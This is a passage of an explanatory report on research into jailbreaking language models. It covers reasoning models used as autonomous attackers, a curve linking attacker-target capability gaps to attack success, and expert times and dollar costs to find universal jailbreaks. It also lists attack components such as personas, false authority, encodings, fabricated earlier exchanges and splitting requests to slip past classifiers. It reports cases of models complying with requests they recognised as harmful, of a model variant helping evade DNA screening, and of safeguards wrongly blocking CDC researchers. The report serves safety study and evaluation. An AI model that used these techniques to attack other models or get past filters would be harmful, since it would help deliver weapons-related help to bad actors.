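| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.00% |

Newer or more capable models were not consistently harder to lead astray. Llama 3.1 70B, released in July 2024, resisted the attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from 2025. The attacks succeeded on two goals against Claude 4 Sonnet and on 63 against DeepSeek-V3.

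The attackers differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 achieved 90% of the goals on at least one target, Grok 3 Mini 87.14%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 71.43% and Qwen3 235B only 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target or confused its own role with the target's.

Hagendorff and colleagues ran two control experiments. When they sent the goals directly to the targets, the average rating was below 0.5, so the conversations made a large difference. They also tried DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before it answers, as the attacker on a random subset of goals. Only four of 900 replies earned a 5, and the average rating was 0.885, compared with 1.845 for DeepSeek-R1 in the main experiment. They conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack. The result is suggestive, but a single non-reasoning attacker can't show that reasoning is necessary. Reasoning is also not sufficient, since Qwen3 235B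 reasons but averaged only 0.55.

The attackers were not fully autonomous. A person had to write detailed instructions on how to conduct the conversation, though only once for all the goals and targets. When told only to jailbreak the target, the attackers did not appear able to succeed.

The paper argues more broadly that AI development may bring an "alignment regression", in which each generation of models supplies better attackers that can break the safeguards of earlier models and sometimes of their contemporaries. This could happen even though developers hope that more capable models will be easier to align. The experiment shows that such attacks can work, but it doesn't measure a trend, because it doesn't compare older and newer attackers from the same model line. The argument also concerns models that stay in use after stronger ones appear, so each new model could still be safer at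 its release than the previous one was at its own.

One remedy in the paper, which needed no retraining, was to attach a fixed instruction to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse firmly if the conversation had escalated towards harm. In a test on ten goals with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 messages obtained a score of 5. The researchers did not test how often the instruction would make a model refuse harmless requests.

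### The gap between attacker and target

In that study, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes noted that a jailbreak had succeeded and then withdrew, citing ethical grounds. Hagendorff and colleagues urge developers to train models not to act as attackers, but people can easily undo such training in open models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did so with 22 open models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, using about 1,500 harmful examples. This changed the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic subjects, by at most four percentage points.

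They then tested more than 600 pairings of these attackers with 29 targets, on 50 HarmBench requests. They used four automated attacks, of which only Crescendo takes several turns. The attacker had up to 25 tries at each request, and each pairing's success rate is that of its most effective attack. Attackers with higher MMLU-Pro scores succeeded more often, and attacks generally succeeded less often against targets with higher scores.

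To combine the two effects, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to the difference in capability. They first convert each percentage *p* to its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. The logit is zero at 50% and grows without limit as *p* approaches 100%. The capability gap δ is the attacker's logit minus the target's:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

For the typical target, attack success then follows

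logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79

Suppose an attacker scores 62% on MMLU-Pro, like the best attacker in the study, and the target scores 80%. Their logits are 0.49 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.90. The right-hand side is then −2.34, which gives a success rate of about 9%. If both have the same score, the gap is zero and the success rate is 31%. To succeed half the time, the attacker needs a gap of 0.46. Against a target that scores 62%, it would have to score about 72%.

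The next table applies the formula to targets of increasing capability. The human attacker's score of 89.8% is the researchers' own assumption.

| Target's score | Attacker fixed at 62% | Human fixed at 89.8% | Attacker always 10 points behind | Attacker always equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 31% | 89% | 18% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% | 64% | 15% | 31% |
| 90% | 2% | 30% | 10% | 31% |
| 95% | under 1% | 11% | 5% | 31% |

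A fixed attacker becomes less effective as targets become more capable, and the researchers predict that human red-teamers will too once models surpass them. If the attacker improves along with the target, so that the gap between them stays the same in logits, its success rate doesn't change. An attacker that stays ten percentage points behind on a test falls further behind in logits as both scores near the top, because a few points there change the odds more than the same points in the middle.

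The formula can also be used to estimate the alignment regression. If the target stays unchanged at 62% while the best available attacker rises from 62% to 90%, the predicted attack success rate goes from 31% to about 90%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise companies to retest the systems they already run whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

When a test compares model generations, the result could depend on whether the attacker also improves. The curve predicts that newer targets will look much safer against a fixed attacker, but no safer against attackers of their own generation. Anthropic's multi-turn scores fell when it adopted a stronger simulated user, as the curve predicts, but Anthropic changed the judge at the same time.

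### How far to trust the curve

The relationship between a target's score and its vulnerability had an R² of 0.83 in this study, far above the institute's 0.097. Part of the difference comes from the range of models. Panfilov and colleagues included models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters alongside leading closed ones, while the institute compared only models near the frontier. A narrower range can weaken a correlation, just as height predicts weight much less well among adults than in a group that also includes toddlers. Panfilov and colleagues also excluded the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B from the calculation, all of which resisted far better than their scores implied.

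Panfilov and colleagues attribute the resistance of those four models, the most informative exceptions, to safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Heavy safety training can therefore make a less capable model hard to break, but a more capable successor can lose that protection.

The choice of models may also explain a contradiction in the literature. Panfilov and colleagues cite *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, as agreeing that more capable models are harder to jailbreak. But Ren and colleagues had reversed their scores so that higher meant safer, so their negative correlations mean that more capable models were easier to jailbreak. Their 26 models included less capable but cautious ones such as Llama 2 7B, and including such models can produce a negative correlation even if capability itself doesn't make models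 easier to jailbreak.

All the targets in the 2025 study also received the system prompt written for Llama 2, to give them the same minimum level of safety. A more capable model is usually better at following a system prompt, so part of its advantage may come from obeying that prompt.

The curve is least certain where it matters most for current models, when the attacker and target are both at the frontier. The study tested no such pair, because every leading closed model in it outscored every attacker. The 31% figure for an attacker and a target that both score 90% therefore assumes that a relationship found among weaker pairs still holds.

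Crescendo also contributed less to the curve than the single-turn attacks. With the same number of queries, it was generally less effective than TAP and PAIR, though it did better on the more resistant targets. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that its original success was due in large part to GPT-4 writing the messages. This supports the idea that escalation depends on a capable attacker, but the slope of a curve for escalation alone is still unknown.

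An attacker's ability also depends on more than its benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues' combined attack, CrescendoX, outperformed both of its source attacks on 19 of 21 targets. In Panfilov's data, stronger attack methods shifted the whole curve, so attackers could succeed at a greater disadvantage. Human attackers also learn. Davies said that over two years of testing, the institute's attackers developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. A forecast that assumes human attackers never improve probably underestimates them.

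Training can strengthen an attacking model in the same way. Attack success correlated more closely with scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than on the scientific and technical ones, and Panfilov and colleagues speculate that persuasive skill explains this. The UK AI Security Institute found that larger models are better at changing people's political views, but that training specifically for persuasion made more difference than size. If the same is true when the target is a model, a small specialised attacker could do much better than expected from its general score.

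### Tracking intent or following the user

Comparing models from the same developer is the fairest way to test whether capability helps a model see where a user is heading or makes it easier to steer, because their safety training is probably similar. The results are mixed. The more capable Claude 4.5 models were better at ignoring hidden instructions, but GPT-5.4 was easier to break in conversation than its smaller versions. Even these comparisons may not isolate the effect of capability, because a developer may have trained its largest model differently.

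Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which highly capable models refused more consistently and weak ones often failed to produce anything harmful. If both effects are present, models in the middle could be the most vulnerable, and whether vulnerability rose or fell with capability would depend on which models a study included. In their own experiment, though, the weaker targets were mostly easy to break, so a lack of ability can't have protected them much.

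Panfilov and colleagues hypothesize that an attack's success depends on the attacker's skill and the extent of the target's safety training. They don't claim that knowledge itself protects a model, and use MMLU-Pro scores as a proxy for safety training only because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use for it. Developers with the most capable models may also invest the most in protecting them, which would produce the same curve even if capability had no effect of its own. The institute likewise attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. It adds that a target's capability can help an attacker when the safeguards don't keep up, for example if the target understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not.

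That explanation also fits the mixed effects of reasoning mode, which depended on what a model had learned to do with its reasoning. It leaves open whether capability helps a model notice escalation, because none of these studies recorded what the targets recognised. Anthropic's reviewers and Fu and colleagues both found models that identified the harm and helped anyway. A more capable model could therefore get better at tracking intent while attacks on it succeeded just as often.

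## Time and cost to break deployed systems

Most of the tests described so far attacked models with few safeguards around them. Deployed products add classifiers and monitoring, so an attacker must get a harmful answer out of the model and past those layers. Most ready-made attacks fail against the best-protected products, so testers measure how many expert hours or dollars a break takes. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of harmful requests. By this measure, the best-protected systems became much harder to break between 2024 and 2026, but very little of the evidence concerns gradual escalation.

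### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute timed how long an expert red-teamer took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The expert took about 10 minutes on the first system, where it was enough to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than 7 hours and required the expert to develop a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well.

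The 40-fold difference therefore reflects the effort needed to find an attack. Someone who obtained the finished attack could use it much faster, until the developer blocked it. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

The institute also compared developers and types of harm, and Davies gave approximate times for both comparisons.

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
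|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Developer, both models recent | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Type of harm, same model | 10 minutes (other harms) | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 30 |

The other two comparisons make the 40-fold rise harder to interpret. The institute did not name the two systems, so they may have come from different developers, and two recent models from different developers could differ tenfold even if they were released at the same time. Each time also comes from one search on one system, and a lucky guess could shorten it by hours. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric".

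The improvement was narrow. Developers had put most of their effort into preventing biological misuse, and some of their classifiers cover only that subject. A user who wanted a different kind of harmful help could still get it from the same model in about ten minutes. The institute also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

The institute attributes the progress to new layers of protection, including further safety training, monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which scan conversations for dangerous content, and faster repair of reported jailbreaks. General capability explained little of the difference between models in resistance to jailbreaks. Despite the progress, by December 2025 the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

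The institute did not publish the methods behind these times, so readers can't tell from them whether gradual escalation became harder. Its experts could use any technique, and a single long prompt may have been quicker to develop than a conversation.

### The institute's tests in 2026

In the institute's later cyberattack tests of OpenAI's models, its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

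Six hours is close to the time for biological misuse on the better-defended 2025 system, and far longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for harms outside biology. Strong protection may have spread to a second subject, but the figures come from different models, and the earlier ten-minute figure covered a mixture of harms.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak also worked in "multi-turn agentic settings". In these settings, the model carries out a long task, using tools and reading the results, so the jailbreak has to keep working over many steps. The user may not have led the model gradually towards the harmful goal.

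The next model, GPT-5.6, did not clearly take longer to break. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

By then, OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on one GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It also said that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier models' safeguards. Neither figure measures how long an attacker would need, and the institute's experts still succeeded.

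Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does the searching, hours of expert time are a poor measure of a system's resistance, and the cost of computing matters more.

### The price of a reliable jailbreak

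In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, estimated such a cost for four leading models in July 2026. They accessed each model through its developer's API, where the developer can add classifiers and other safeguards to the model's own training.

The team broke published jailbreaks down into 67 components, such as a fictional document with a gap to fill, a persona, a false claim of authority or an encoding to disguise the request. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. Because developers often block widely shared prompts, the team adapted known methods instead of copying the exact prompts. The test therefore detects general resistance somewhat better than replaying old attacks would.

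The 360 harmful goals covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The team screened each combination on eight goals per area, retested the promising ones on 24 other goals, and tested those that remained on all 72 goals in that area. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
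|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert mostly exploited the same weak areas as the random search, but more efficiently. About 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one area, compared with about 6% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 46% and 2%. For cyber threats alone, a random search on Grok cost $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

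The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, because the team found no universal jailbreak for either model and could not calculate an average. Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, so many of the more than 100 million combinations could still work. The dollar figures all apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

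The test conditions differed slightly between models, although the announcement describes them as identical. The team tested Gemini two weeks before the other three and capped its replies at a shorter length. The team first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting, while Grok and Gemini ran at their highest. Timm and colleagues consider models generally harder to jailbreak when they reason more, so this difference did not favour the two models that withstood the attacks.

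The automated judge probably made the counts too low. On 600 human-labelled responses, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If it missed the same share in all cases, an attack that worked on every goal would score about 76%, barely above the threshold. But this error is too small to explain why two models had hundreds of universal jailbreaks and the others had none.

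### Older and newer versions on FAR.AI's test

Timm and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in either. The test therefore can't distinguish Anthropic's newer model from its older one, or OpenAI's from its older one. Detecting any improvement would require stronger attacks.

Grok did not improve overall. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 had as many or more in the other four areas, and the random search found more on it in total. The biological result is uncertain, because the judge missed about a third of the real jailbreaks in that area. At that rate, an attack that always worked would score only about 67%, too low to qualify. Ten attacks did qualify on Grok 4.3, so the judge must have been more accurate on some attacks than on others. Still, a modest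 change in how Grok worded its answers could have pushed several below the threshold.

Timm and colleagues judge that, over a longer period, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards have become much more robust. They attribute this to more than a year of work on layered defences, beginning with Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI's for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The leaderboard can't measure that change because none of its models is old enough.

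Other rankings show a similar spread. In its July 2026 security index, F5 Labs (2026) scored recent flagship models from 16.25 (Grok 4.3) to 93.08 (Claude Sonnet 5), although their average performance on capability tests varied fairly little. Open models have the further disadvantage that developers can't repair copies people have already downloaded. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that one fixed string could be reused across many harmful requests to one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

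FAR.AI's test deliberately excluded gradual escalation. Some attacks included a second message after the model's first reply, such as a request for more detail, but the wording was fixed in advance. Others inserted invented earlier exchanges in which the model appeared to have already complied. Like escalation, this uses the conversation history to influence the model, but it skips the steps at which the model could detect the escalation and stop. The team left out every attack that adapts to the target's replies because running thousands of them would have cost too much, but it acknowledges that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems.

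This explains why FAR.AI found nothing in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol while the UK institute broke both. The institute's experts could study each refusal and adjust. They also attacked some versions that OpenAI later patched. At their pace on GPT-5.5, an expert would have to charge more than about $2,300 an hour for a jailbreak to cost $14,000. A blind search can therefore cost far more than a skilled attacker would need to spend.

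Timm and colleagues also asked the models whether the requests were harmful. In chemistry and explosives, where human experts disagreed most about the test questions, every model recognised almost every request as harmful and refused it when there was no jailbreak. Grok and Gemini could therefore recognise a request as harmful and still comply, as Claude models and small reasoning models did in other tests.

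### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers far more models than FAR.AI's leaderboard and includes multi-turn attacks. Gray Swan also built CYGNET, one of the models Scale AI's red-teamers attacked in 2024. Two of the tracker's benchmarks measure how well safeguards resist jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons, and each had results for 54 models in early December 2026. The score is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so lower is safer. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

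The table shows three models from November 2026. The figures in the last two columns come from the formula for repeated tries and are too high if some requests always fail.

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 51% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 69% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 95% | 96% |

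A 1.4% attack success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying for hours, unless the developer detects the attempts and closes the account.

Gray Swan combines single-turn and multi-turn attacks in these scores. The combined rate would not reveal whether a model resists single prompts almost perfectly but is several times weaker in conversation, as GPT-5.4 was in Cisco's test. The three scores also can't show progress between generations, because the two GPT-6.2 models belong to the same generation, and Gemini 4 Neon's rate per attempt can't be compared with the number of universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

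Gray Swan also runs public competitions, where people write and adapt the attacks. From 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of messages. About a quarter of participants (1,179) achieved at least one break. Across the 24 models that Gray Swan ranked, the break rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

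The competition counts every user message as an attempt, which makes escalation look less effective than it is. If a participant sends nine harmless messages to prepare and succeeds with the tenth, the success rate for that conversation is 10%, while a single prompt that works half the time would score 50%. To measure escalation, Gray Swan would need to report successes per conversation and separate the conversations that used escalation from the rest.

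### Gradual escalation against finished products

In the clearest case of gradual escalation against complete products, reported in July 2026, Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Five turns take a few minutes, while the UK institute needed hours. Both results can be true of the same product because they measure different things. Cisco's figure is the length of a successful conversation, and its researchers may have tried many others first. They also needed only some information that the product should have withheld, while the institute required one method that reliably produced accurate answers to many requests.

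Outside red-teamers also got some harmful help from Claude Fable 5.1, mainly by splitting a task into requests that were each acceptable rather than by escalating within one conversation.

System-level safeguards could in principle make escalation much less effective, because a classifier that reads the final answer can block dangerous instructions no matter how the user got the model to produce them. A user can respond by asking for pieces that are each too incomplete to trigger the classifier. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend that filters also check the conversation's history. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 include automated systems that scan for unsafe patterns across separate conversations.

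GPT-5.6 Sol also has classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. Their value against escalation is harder to predict. In Microsoft's experiments on Llama 3, a harmful reply looked less harmful in the model's internal activity when more of the preceding conversation was present. OpenAI's classifiers are newer and may have been trained on long conversations, so this result may not apply to them. A published multi-turn test with these safeguards on and off would show how much they help.

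Stricter safeguards also block legitimate users. The Next Web reported that Claude had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI accepted that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 would inconvenience some users, and it let them retry blocked requests on a less capable model. Jailbreaks may therefore take longer partly because models refuse more people, and none of the expert timings includes a rate of wrongful refusals.

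### How classifiers can hide a change in the model

A test of the complete system can miss a serious change in one of its parts. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, found such a change in GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release. SecureBio had access to several variants of the model with different safeguards. In one of its tests, it asks the model, working as an agent, to get dangerous genetic sequences past DNA manufacturers' screening.

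| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Early, biological classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated, biological classifiers off | 100% |
| Production safeguards on, all three configurations | 100% |
| No biological safeguards in the model or around it | 0% |

Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request on this test with their classifiers off. The early GPT-6.2 variant had almost entirely stopped refusing. In some cases, it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped with the evasion. This reduced the immediate risk, but the resulting methods might also work on a dangerous sequence.

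Anyone who tested only the production versions would have seen 100% throughout. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October 2026 and received updated variants on 6 November, eleven days before the release. The updated variants restored the refusals on this test. This does not show that the model would refuse related requests in a different form, or the same request after gradual escalation, which the test does not include.

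The loss would have mattered if an attacker had got past the classifiers, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer. The updated variant still refuses requests that get past the classifiers, while the early variant would have refused only about one in fifty. An attacker might also overcome the updated variant's refusals, but would have to defeat two protections instead of one.

Filters also make it difficult to learn how a model would have behaved. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, an API filter blocked 40% of all tasks before they reached the model, and the model itself refused another 20%. The model therefore refused a third of the tasks it received. The overall refusal rate would still be 60% if a new model refused nothing and a stricter filter blocked 60% of tasks.

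Developers can change these filters at any time without releasing a new model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its refusal test shift from one day to the next, which it cites as evidence of such changes. Two tests of the same product a month apart may therefore measure different systems. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report results for each major configuration they offer, along with how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.
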